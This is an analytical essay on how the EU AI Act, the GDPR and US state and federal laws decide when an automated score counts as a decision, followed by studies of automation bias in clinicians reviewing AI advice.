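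**Detecting patterns in past decisions.** The standard example is a system that finds anomalies in a teacher's grading. This condition allows a system a more substantive role than the other conditions do, because the system's output can lead someone to reopen a completed assessment. The Commission therefore requires that the human assessment be complete, that the system only compare it with earlier decisions, and that a person properly review any discrepancy before changing the result. The reviewer has to consider both the system's output and the evidence behind the original assessment, so the system should explain the discrepancy as well as flag it.

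**Preparatory tasks** come before the assessment and include indexing, searching and linking files. Whether a task is preparatory depends on its role in the process and how close it comes to the final human decision. General supporting information can be preparatory, but a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case cannot.

The Commission illustrates that line with chatbots for officials who handle benefit claims. A chatbot that answers factual questions about an applicant, such as their age, can be exempt because it retrieves existing information without evaluating it. A chatbot that answers legal questions about whether a particular applicant qualifies for care benefits is high-risk, even though the official makes the final decision and remains responsible for it. A tool that only points to the relevant legislation and internal guidelines can also be exempt because it does not analyse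 the case.

This is a sensible place to draw the line, though the line can be hard to find in practice. Suppose an official describes a claimant's circumstances and asks the reference tool which provisions apply. If the tool returns only the section on people who left a job voluntarily, it has in effect suggested how to characterise the claim.

### Profiling cancels the exemption

A provider can't use the filter for a system that profiles people, however little the system's output affects the decision. Profiling has three elements: the processing is automated, it uses personal data, and its aim is to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as health, reliability or performance at work. Processing by an AI system is always automated, so the provider has to examine the other two elements.

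Classifying people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may not involve any prediction or judgement about them. According to the European Commission, a customs system also does not profile people when it uses shipping routes and payment methods to estimate whether goods break import rules. But a system can lose the exemption by profiling someone other than the subject of the decision. In a recruitment example, a tool looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions and also evaluates the interviewers' personal characteristics. Comparing decisions alone might have met the pattern-detection condition, but the tool is not exempt because it also evaluates the interviewers.

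The exception is broad because it is hard to assess a person automatically without evaluating some personal aspect. The filter therefore mainly exempts systems that handle documents, language or records of officials' decisions. An employer's tool that gives each applicant a rough reliability score stays high-risk even if managers almost always ignore the score.

### Four tools in a benefits office

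Suppose a public office is considering four AI tools, each connected in some way with deciding who receives housing benefit. An official signs every decision.

| Tool | Likely result under the draft guidelines | Change that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts documents by type and marks exact duplicates | Exempt as a narrow procedural task | It ranks applications by urgency |
| Cites general law and internal guidance | Exempt as a preparatory task | It says how the law applies to this applicant |
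| Flags past decisions that differ from similar cases | Exempt as pattern detection, if officials properly review the flags | It proposes outcomes for live cases or rates the officials |
| Scores an applicant's likelihood of fraud or long-term dependency | High-risk | The office stops using it to evaluate people |

The sorting tool could fall outside the list if it only determined which department should assess an application. The European Commission excludes such allocation from the listed use because it doesn't evaluate eligibility, so the provider would have no exemption to document or register. Ranking the applications is different because, when housing or staff time is scarce, an applicant's place in the queue can determine whether help arrives in time.

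The tool that flags inconsistent decisions works on finished cases and reports to someone in quality control. It might show that one team rejects claims from lodgers far more often than other teams. An official can then examine the files and decide whether the difference has a good explanation. If the tool derived its own criteria from past decisions and suggested results for new claims, it would no longer meet the condition.

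The scoring tool is high-risk even if it never recommends a refusal. It profiles the applicant, and its score can influence whether that person receives the benefit. The Commission also treats a simpler tool as high-risk, even though it only flags possible irregularities in live applications for a human to investigate. Such a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal.

Detection alone therefore does not make a tool low-risk. The tool that flags past decisions and the tool that flags live claims both leave the next step to an official. The first is exempt because it prompts a check on the office's own work, but the second is not, because it exposes an applicant to further scrutiny. If the office linked all four tools into one system, the exempt ones could lose their exemption, because the Commission would assess the combined system.

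### Why adding a reviewer does not change the class

The official's signature on every decision did not affect the scoring tool's classification, because human review does not change a system's intended purpose (paragraph 70 of the draft). In paragraph 71, the European Commission allows the type and degree of human involvement to count under the filter, but only as evidence that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. A provider therefore can't obtain the exemption just by requiring a person to approve the output.

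This order makes sense because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If a promise of human review removed a system from the high-risk class, the provider would no longer have to make that review workable by designing the system so that the reviewer could understand and override it.

The quality of human review also varies between customers, and the provider has to classify the system before selling it. One benefits office might give officials an hour for each claim and another two minutes. If human review lowered a system's risk class, a provider could also avoid the high-risk duties by adding a sentence about human approval to the manual.

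However, the Act puts very different arrangements in one class. A system that refuses claims by itself has the same status as one whose recommendations two officials reconsider from the original file. The second protects applicants much better against software errors, assuming that the officials really do review the file. Its provider may need simpler oversight measures under Article 14, but the other duties are much the same. A provider also gets no lighter class for leaving the decision to people, whereas EU device law allows one in some cases, as with the depression program under Rule 22.

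The argument for putting purpose first seems stronger, mainly because a provider can so easily promise human review. But the Commission's examples don't consistently put purpose first. One system summarises medical reports for a case handler who will grant or deny healthcare benefits. The Commission exempts it partly because the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The system produces the same summary whether or not the handler opens the reports, and a summary that omits a diagnosis could easily change the outcome. The exemption therefore appears to depend heavily on the human check.

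The exemption also removes the high-risk duties of both the provider and the office that uses the system. The high-risk rules would then not require anyone to make sure that the handler reads the reports, though other law might. A similar but more convincing example is a system that transcribes and summarises an interview between a case handler and an applicant. The handler heard what the applicant said and can check the summary, whereas someone who has read only a summary of a medical report does not know what is missing.

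### Self-assessment and the fixed list

Providers decide for themselves whether the filter applies, and avoiding the cost of the high-risk duties gives them a motive to describe an evaluation as preparation. Most of the safeguards take effect after the provider has decided. The provider's written assessment must describe the system's purpose, explain why the use is on the list, identify the condition that applies and show that the system doesn't profile people. Authorities can demand this document, re-examine the classification and order corrections. They can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

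An authority can use these powers only after it notices a doubtful exemption, so the public register is important. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, kept the duty to register exempt systems but reduced the information required from providers. Its preamble describes registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC criticised the political deal behind the amendment for weakening protections, while the industry groups CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE wanted deeper simplification.

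Requiring an independent check of every exemption would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would also subject file-sorting software to pre-market review. A narrower option is to check only exemptions that depend on a human reading the source material, because in those cases the provider's description is least informative about what will happen in use.

The list can also leave out systems that have a large effect on people, because it goes by purpose. Annex III includes AI whose provider intends it to influence elections or voting behaviour, if voters are directly exposed to the output. *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), from the pro-democracy organisation EPD, argues that this focus on intention makes it very difficult to classify election-related systems as high-risk. The draft guidelines exclude general recommender systems that show political content among other things, while acknowledging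 that they may influence political opinions. A chatbot that a small party builds to win over voters is on the list, though it may reach far fewer people than a recommender system.

EPD would also include systems that analyse voter data when their output feeds directly into messages or other activities aimed at voters. This would put more weight on how the output is used and less on the analytical technique. EPD still considers the draft a positive step and finds its scope much broader than expected.

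The argument for a fixed list is that a company can consult it before building anything. The Commission must review the list every year and can add uses without a new act of Parliament and Council. When it adds a use, it must consider, among other factors, how autonomously the system acts, whether a human can override it, how dependent people are on the outcome and how easily that outcome can be reversed. Decision authority therefore helps determine what goes on the list, though it hardly affects how the list is interpreted afterwards. But the Commission can add a use only if it falls within the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Even a dangerous use outside those areas could be added only through new legislation.

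It is unclear how many systems the high-risk class will contain. The European Commission says that most AI systems pose limited or no risk, but this is a qualitative judgement, not an estimate. The EU database should eventually provide better evidence, since it will record exempt systems and most of the high-risk systems on the list. It will still miss systems that their providers wrongly believe are outside the list.

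### When the rules start

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The 2026 amendment moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. For regulated products, FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows a move from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legislators postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's research service reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The standards bodies published one relevant standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

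The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for issuing the guidelines. It released only a draft on 19 May, Duball (2026) reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The consultation ran until 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. In September, EPD expected the final version by the end of the year, but the Commission had not announced its adoption by early December. The draft's examples of exempt and high-risk systems could therefore still change.

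A system that reaches the market before the cut-off date does not have to meet the high-risk requirements until its design changes significantly. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendment, this also applies to later copies of the same type and model. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, according to the European Commission. A benefits office that already uses a scoring tool could therefore keep using it until then without meeting those requirements, provided that the tool's design does not change significantly.

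## How much influence must a score have before the law treats it as a decision?

One company often calculates a credit score and another acts on it. The credit agency can argue that it only supplied information, and the bank can argue that one of its officers made the decision. A lawmaker who wants to give the applicant rights therefore has to decide how much influence the score must have before those rights apply. Some laws cover only decisions that a machine makes almost alone, while others cover any use that is more than trivial. US credit law mostly avoids the problem by attaching duties to the refusal, whether a person or a score caused it.

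### Article 22 and the SCHUFA case

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. If "solely" is taken literally, a bank could easily avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes.

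The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) greatly narrowed that loophole in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions about contracts. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

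Article 22 has three conditions, and the CJEU found that all of them were met:

1. *There must be a decision.* The GDPR does not define the word. The court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness.
2. *The decision must rest solely on automated processing.* SCHUFA's calculation did, and nobody disputed that it was profiling.
3. *It must have legal or similarly significant effects.* The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

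The court treats a score as a decision in its own right if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court also describes this as the score playing "a determining role" in granting credit.

The result depended mostly on the first condition. Because the court treated the credit agency's score as the decision, "solely" applied to the agency's calculation, in which no human took part. The bank employee's role mattered only under the third condition, as evidence of how closely the bank followed the score. Article 22 still requires a decision without human involvement, but when one company passes a score to another, the test in practice is whether the score usually determines the outcome.

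### The gap the court wanted to close

The CJEU adopted this reading mainly because it saw a gap in legal protection and a risk of circumvention if the score were treated as a merely preparatory step. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not be making automated decisions, so it would not owe the applicant the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires from those who make them. The bank might owe that information, but it generally doesn't have it, because the agency keeps its method secret. The score would also escape the other safeguards in Article 22, even though it had all but determined the outcome.

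Credit scores can still be lawful after the ruling. Article 22 prohibits automated decisions in principle, whether or not anyone objects, but it has three exceptions. A company may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

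A score's legal status depends on what its recipient does with it. The same number could be a decision if the bank receiving it follows it, but only information if the bank treats it as one factor among six. The agency may not know how a given bank uses its scores. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for commentary on constitutional law, noted that it was not obvious that a SCHUFA score is a decision and that the CJEU's answer rested on a factual finding about the banks. A national court with different evidence could reach a different answer, and the CJEU set no percentage threshold for when a bank draws "strongly" on a score.

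This drawback seems tolerable, since an agency that sells scores for lending decisions can ask its clients how they use them. Legislators could instead fill the information gap without calling the score a decision, by requiring the bank to obtain an explanation from the agency and pass it on. The CJEU didn't have that option because it had to apply the GDPR as it stood.

### What the applicant is entitled to know

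In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU took up the follow-up question of how much a scoring company has to explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency pleaded trade secrecy and lost in court in 2019, but the city of Vienna then declined to enforce the judgment, saying the agency had already disclosed enough.

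The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score indicating very good credit standing, although the assessment that led to the refusal had evidently produced a different result. An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought that CK needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the agency should list scores produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

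The CJEU held that the GDPR contains "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form that is concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets that standard, and a complex system does not excuse the company from this duty. For profiling like this, the court suggested it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that her score would have passed if she had owed €4,000 on her cards instead of €9,000.

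Such an explanation is more useful to most applicants than a formula because it tells them what to dispute or change, but it is also easier to get wrong without anyone noticing. CK could tell something was wrong only because the refusal came with a good score. As part of its answer to this problem, the court requires a company that cites trade secrets or other people's personal data as grounds for withholding information to give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. A national rule like Austria's, which generally excluded access when a trade secret was at risk, is incompatible with the GDPR.

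The right to an explanation of the logic behind a score applies to automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. If a bank gives a score little weight, the score may not meet the SCHUFA test. The applicant can then still ask for her personal data, but she may have no right to the explanation.

### Credit scoring and fraud in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers credit scoring regardless of how heavily a lender relies on the score. Point 5(b) of Annex III lists AI systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. The exemption in Article 6(3) usually won't apply, because it excludes systems that profile people, and assessing whether someone will repay a loan is profiling. A system whose score is one of six factors a bank considers is therefore high-risk under the AI Act, though its output might not be a decision under the GDPR. Point 5(b) covers only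 natural persons, so it doesn't include systems that rate companies.

Most of the AI Act's duties fall on the provider before sale, while the GDPR gives a refused applicant recourse afterwards. Article 86 of the AI Act does give the applicant a right to have the deployer explain the role a high-risk system played in a decision, but only where other EU law does not already provide that right.

Point 5(b) has an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. A fraud flag can stop a loan just as a low score can, and it may be harder to contest because banks are reluctant to reveal what triggered it. The exception also seems inconsistent with the treatment of public benefits. The European Commission's draft guidelines class a tool as high-risk if it flags possible irregularities in live benefit claims, but a bank's tool that does nearly the same job could be exempt.

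Article 22 of the GDPR has no equivalent exception. The regulation's preamble lists automated decisions for fraud monitoring among those that EU or national law may authorise. This implies that a bank needs such an authorisation, or one of the other two grounds, before it automatically refuses people because of a fraud flag. Here the GDPR, which regulates by decision authority, protects more applicants than the law that regulates by purpose.

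### The American duty to give reasons

US lenders have had to explain refusals for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a creditor generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A creditor that refuses must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The same duty applies whether a loan officer, a points-based scorecard or a machine-learning model produced the refusal.

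When an applicant falls short of a creditor's qualifying score, Regulation B requires the creditor to identify what lowered the score, such as a short credit history or high balances. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. A lender that cannot extract these reasons from a model therefore has a legal problem with using it.

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a lender relies on a report from a credit agency. The lender must name the agency and tell the applicant that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. In US law, the lender is the decision-maker and owes the reasons, however much the score influenced the decision. Under SCHUFA, by contrast, a credit agency in the EU may be the decision-maker and may owe the explanation.

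An advantage of the American arrangement is that nobody has to prove how much the score influenced the decision. It also covers refusals made by people, which matters because an officer's unexplained hunch can harm an applicant as much as a model can. But neither statute entitles the applicant to have a person reconsider the application, whereas Article 22 does when a lender relies on the contract or consent exception.

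The duty to give reasons has survived the recent changes in US policy, although the states have changed their rules far more than the federal government has. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed amendments to Regulation B in November 2025, but these concerned discrimination claims and special lending programmes, not the notice of reasons.

### Colorado replaces one test with another

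Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law in May 2024, according to *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon. The act covered AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one. Under the act's definition, an output had to do little more than assist in making the decision and be capable of altering its outcome to count as a substantial factor.

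Colorado's original AI act never took effect. A presidential executive order of December 2025 singled it out as "excessive State regulation", the AI developer xAI sued in April 2026 to have it struck down, and the US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side (Holland & Knight, 2026). Colorado's governor signed a replacement on 14 May. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's pending challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

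The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops the impact assessments and risk-management programmes of the 2024 act. It covers automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision in a field such as lending, housing or employment. The test has two parts:

- The output is more than a minimal factor in making the decision.
- The output affects the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring, recommending or limiting the options.

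Colorado's bill excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses. It also excludes tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review. Activities related to fraud prevention are excluded too, so the bill leaves fraud flags uncovered, as the AI Act does.

The AI Act's filter also depends on material influence, but an EU provider assesses it before selling the system. In Colorado, influence depends on how a particular lender uses the output in an actual decision. Colorado's approach is closer to what an applicant experiences, but the degree of influence is much harder to know in advance.

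If the score meets the test and the decision goes against the applicant, the lender has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in it. The applicant may correct errors in their personal data, though not the score itself, and may ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. A lender can use its federal refusal notice for the Colorado disclosure if it also contains what Colorado requires. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, so an applicant who gets no notice cannot sue under the act.

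### How trivial is "more than minimal"?

The answer then depends on how "minimal", or *de minimis* in the statute, is defined. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, offered two readings for comment. Under Standard 1, a factor is minimal only if its effect on the outcome is trifling, trivial or incidental, and it does not become minimal just because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor is minimal if it is not "a substantial factor", which can be shown by pointing to other factors that played a significantly larger role. Standard 2 reuses the language of the repealed act but gives it a narrower meaning.

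Both versions presume that an output such as a score materially influences a decision if it is about the person concerned, the decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision (or used it to screen the data), and the outcome agrees with it. The lender can rebut this presumption, and the two standards differ mainly in what the lender must show to do so.

Suppose a loan officer sees a low score, reads the whole file and refuses the loan because the applicant's income is unstable. Under Standard 1, the lender would ideally show that the officer recorded a judgement before seeing the score. This officer saw the score first, so the lender would need other persuasive evidence that the judgement was independent. Under Standard 2, the lender could rely on the officer's review if the file contained substantial relevant information that supported the refusal, and the officer had the authority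 and knowledge to decide on it. If the score had prompted the officer to notice the unstable income, that influence would be very hard to detect under Standard 2.

The department chose Standard 2 in an interim draft of 6 October, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. The Chamber welcomed the choice but wants the department to remove agreement between score and outcome as a trigger. Crenshaw argues that the rule treats correlation as causation and penalises accuracy, because a trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion as an accurate tool on independent grounds falls under the presumption.

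His logic is right, since agreement alone doesn't prove influence. But a presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and the lender holds the file, the officer's notes and the system's logs, while the applicant has only a letter. Putting the burden on the lender also gives it a reason to record why its officers refused people. On the other side, privacy and consumer groups led by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) urged the department to strengthen the rules.

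### California asks what the human did

California's privacy regulations for automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's act. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, and the word "substantially" adds less than one might expect. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that a business substantially replaces human decision-making only if it uses the output to make a significant decision *without human involvement*. A person counts as involved if that person:

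- knows how to interpret and use the output;
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

California's rules therefore still cover a lender whose officer signs without reading, but not one whose officer does all three things, even if the score still weighs heavily. The EU's SCHUFA test instead depends on how closely the lender's decisions follow the score. If an officer studies every file and still refuses nearly everyone with a low score, the system is out of scope in California, but the score may still play a determining role in the EU.

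As written, Colorado's statute is broader than California's rules because it covers technology that guides or assists a decision. Standard 2 would bring the two closer in practice, since its grounds for rebuttal (independent review, understanding and authority) closely resemble California's test of human involvement. The main remaining difference is that a Colorado lender would face a presumption against it whenever its decision matches the score.

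The two states also differ over which outcomes count. California covers the provision or denial of a service, while Colorado also covers prices and terms that are likely to limit someone's access to it. A lender that approves low-scoring applicants at a very high interest rate might face duties in Colorado but not in California. With some exceptions, California requires covered businesses to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Zweifel-Keegan considers this a stronger remedy than Colorado's.

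### What happened in New York City

Unlike these state rules, New York City's hiring law has been in force long enough to show how companies behave under an influence test. Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring or promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects, or scores highly, people of different sexes, races and ethnicities.

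The city's consumer protection department then defined "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. The law does not cover an employer that weights a score equally with an interview, even if the score eliminates a candidate the interviewer liked.

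For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a team that included 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires, much as a job seeker would. They found 13 notices to candidates and 18 bias audits, which means about 95% of the employers had posted no audit.

That figure does not mean that 95% broke the law. Some employers may use no such tools, and others may have concluded that their tools don't weigh heavily enough for the law to apply. Employers don't have to publish that conclusion or their reasons, so outsiders cannot tell an exempt company from one that is ignoring its duties. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this. Employers also have an incentive to decide they are out of scope and publish nothing, because posting an audit with poor results gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue them for discrimination.

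In a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, many of them involved in the audits. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime, partly because it didn't clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor. Sixteen interviews can't establish how common a problem is, but they help explain the low count on the websites.

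A state audit later reached a similar view of enforcement. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reported that the city had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in the two years from July 2023. The city department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Relying on complaints was never likely to work well, because rejected candidates usually cannot know that a tool was involved, let alone how much it counted.

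The Colorado and California tests share some of this weakness, since businesses in both states first judge for themselves whether they are covered. Colorado's presumption should help, because an investigator can check three facts instead of working out how much weight a company gives a score. The AI Act's list avoids the problem for credit scoring, since a provider cannot escape coverage by arguing that lenders give its score little weight.

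### One loan application

Suppose a lender buys scores from an outside agency and sets a cutoff. It refuses 95% of applicants who score below the cutoff, and an officer signs each refusal. One of those refused is a woman who applied for a personal loan. The table assumes that the lender operates in every place mentioned and that each law already applies.

| Law | What brings a case under it | The refused loan |
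|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | Very probably covered |
| AI Act, point 5(b) | An AI system intended to assess creditworthiness | Covered, if the scoring system is AI |
| US federal credit law | Refusal of credit | Covered |
| Colorado, 2026 act | Material influence on the decision | Covered, unless the lender rebuts the presumption |
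| California | No real human involvement | Probably exempt because of the type of data |
| New York City | Substantial assistance in an employment decision | Not covered |

Under the GDPR, 95% looks like "almost all cases", and the agency calculated the score automatically regardless of the officer's signature. The agency would then owe the applicant an explanation and would need one of the three exceptions. If the lender calculated the score itself, there would be no second company and no information gap, so a court might ask whether the lender's own refusal was solely automated. European data protection authorities do not accept token human involvement, according to guidelines that the CJEU cites on other points. A bare signature would probably not take the refusal outside Article 22, but a real review might.

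The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it does not give the refusal rate for everyone else. A better measure of the cutoff's influence compares similar applicants on either side of it:

$$\Delta = P(\text{refused} \mid \text{just below}) - P(\text{refused} \mid \text{just above})$$

If the lender refuses 95% of applicants just below the line and 20% of those just above it, crossing the line changes the chance of refusal by 75 percentage points, so the cutoff plainly decides most of these cases. If it instead refuses 90% of those just above, the difference is only five points, and something else is driving the refusals. The score could still matter in other ways, such as when officers give it weight throughout its range. None of these laws requires this calculation, but a lender or regulator with the loan records could do it in an afternoon.

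The **AI Act** applies because of the system's purpose, so neither the 95% nor the signature matters. A cutoff alone is a fixed rule, not AI, but the model that produces the score usually is AI because it infers its output from data. **US federal law** applies because the lender refused credit. The lender must tell the applicant what specifically counted against her, and "your score was below our cutoff" is not specific enough.

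In Colorado, all three parts of the presumption are present, since the score is about the applicant, the officer had it before signing and the refusal agrees with it. The lender cannot rebut the presumption with the officer's signature. It might argue that it applied a hard cutoff, since the interim draft, according to Crenshaw, accepts consistently applied hard cutoffs as rebuttal evidence. The August text gave the example of a minimum school grade and referred to *other* deciding factors, which suggests that the cutoff has to be on something other than the system's own output. That must be the better reading, because otherwise a lender could escape the act by following the score more mechanically. Even if a cutoff on the score did count, this lender would struggle, since it approves 5% of the people below its cutoff and so doesn't apply it consistently.

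California lists lending among its significant decisions, and a loan officer who only signs off on a score's result would not meet its test of human involvement. But the state's privacy law exempts personal information that financial firms handle under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, and the information in a consumer's loan application normally falls under that exemption. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) notes that Colorado's act covers data sets that California's rules exempt. For lending, that difference is probably larger than the one between the states' standards of "materially influence" and "substantially replace".

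New York City's law does not cover loans, but it would apply to a recruiter with the same figures, who rejected 95% of candidates below a cutoff, if the score outweighed every other criterion. The figures suggest that it did, but the recruiter would be the first to judge this and might never have to show that judgement to anyone.

Suppose the officer starts to read each file properly and has the authority to approve the loan. The AI Act and federal credit law would apply as before. In Colorado, the lender would now have a good argument that the score was a minimal factor, provided the rest of the file supported the refusals. California's rules would no longer apply, even without the data exemption. Under the GDPR, the answer would depend on whether the refusals still tracked the score. If the officer still refused 95% of applicants below the cutoff, the agency would struggle to show that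 its score was no longer the decision.

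## Does a person who makes the final call really hold the authority?

If a loan officer signs every refusal that a score suggests, the officer has the formal authority, but the score mostly determines who is refused. Regulators who treat advisory systems more lightly, as the FDA has since January 2026 with software that gives doctors a single recommendation, assume that a person who is free to disagree sometimes will, and for good reasons. The FDA itself worries about automation bias, though Cooley points out that the agency supports this concern with a single journal article from 2004. Newer experiments, which provide much better evidence, show people following wrong advice, as the FDA fears, but also rejecting correct advice.

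### When the advice is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 breast X-rays with suggestions from a purported AI system. Each suggestion was a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors choose the next step in a patient's care. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

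| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, got most of these cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. But the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, notes that the readers were responding to a simulated product. The researchers also set the product to be wrong in 30% of the later cases. Because the experiment compares right suggestions with wrong ones, some of the gap may exist because the right ones helped readers.

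Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without AI. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings.

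Language models might be harder to resist than a category on a screen, because they can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. But there is good evidence that doctors follow wrong advice from such models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

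The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations shown to half of the physicians. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% in the group with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The scores are averaged over all six cases, so if the whole loss came from the three with errors, the physicians lost an average of about 28 points on those. The trial had no group without AI, so it measures how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than with right advice. The loss compared with no advice could be smaller.

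In two experiments, *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) tested whether physicians using an AI system would notice that it wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. The physicians could see from the recoveries that the classification made no difference, but they still gave the treatment more often to the "sensitive" patients and judged it more effective for them, even in the experiment where it didn't work for anyone. Treating these patients more often also gave the physicians more chances to see them recover. These results are a problem for any rule that relies on reviewers to learn a system's weaknesses on the job.

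People reviewing AI advice still seem to have some ability to tell good advice from bad, though often less than the law assumes. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, found that wrong advice often lowered performance, but that people agreed with it less often than with correct advice. Experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow it.

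### When people reject good advice

Reviewers can also do harm by disagreeing. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six cases in an hour, half with a language model and half without. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it, yet the physicians who used it gained almost nothing. They may have rejected its advice or asked it the wrong questions, but the scores alone don't show which.

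*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* shows rejection more directly. Doctors looked for signs of disease in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and ended with a wrong diagnosis, while in only about 8% a correct suggestion led them to change a wrong diagnosis to a right one. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first answer even though the AI agreed with it. The experience that helps doctors resist bad advice may also make them worse at using correct advice.

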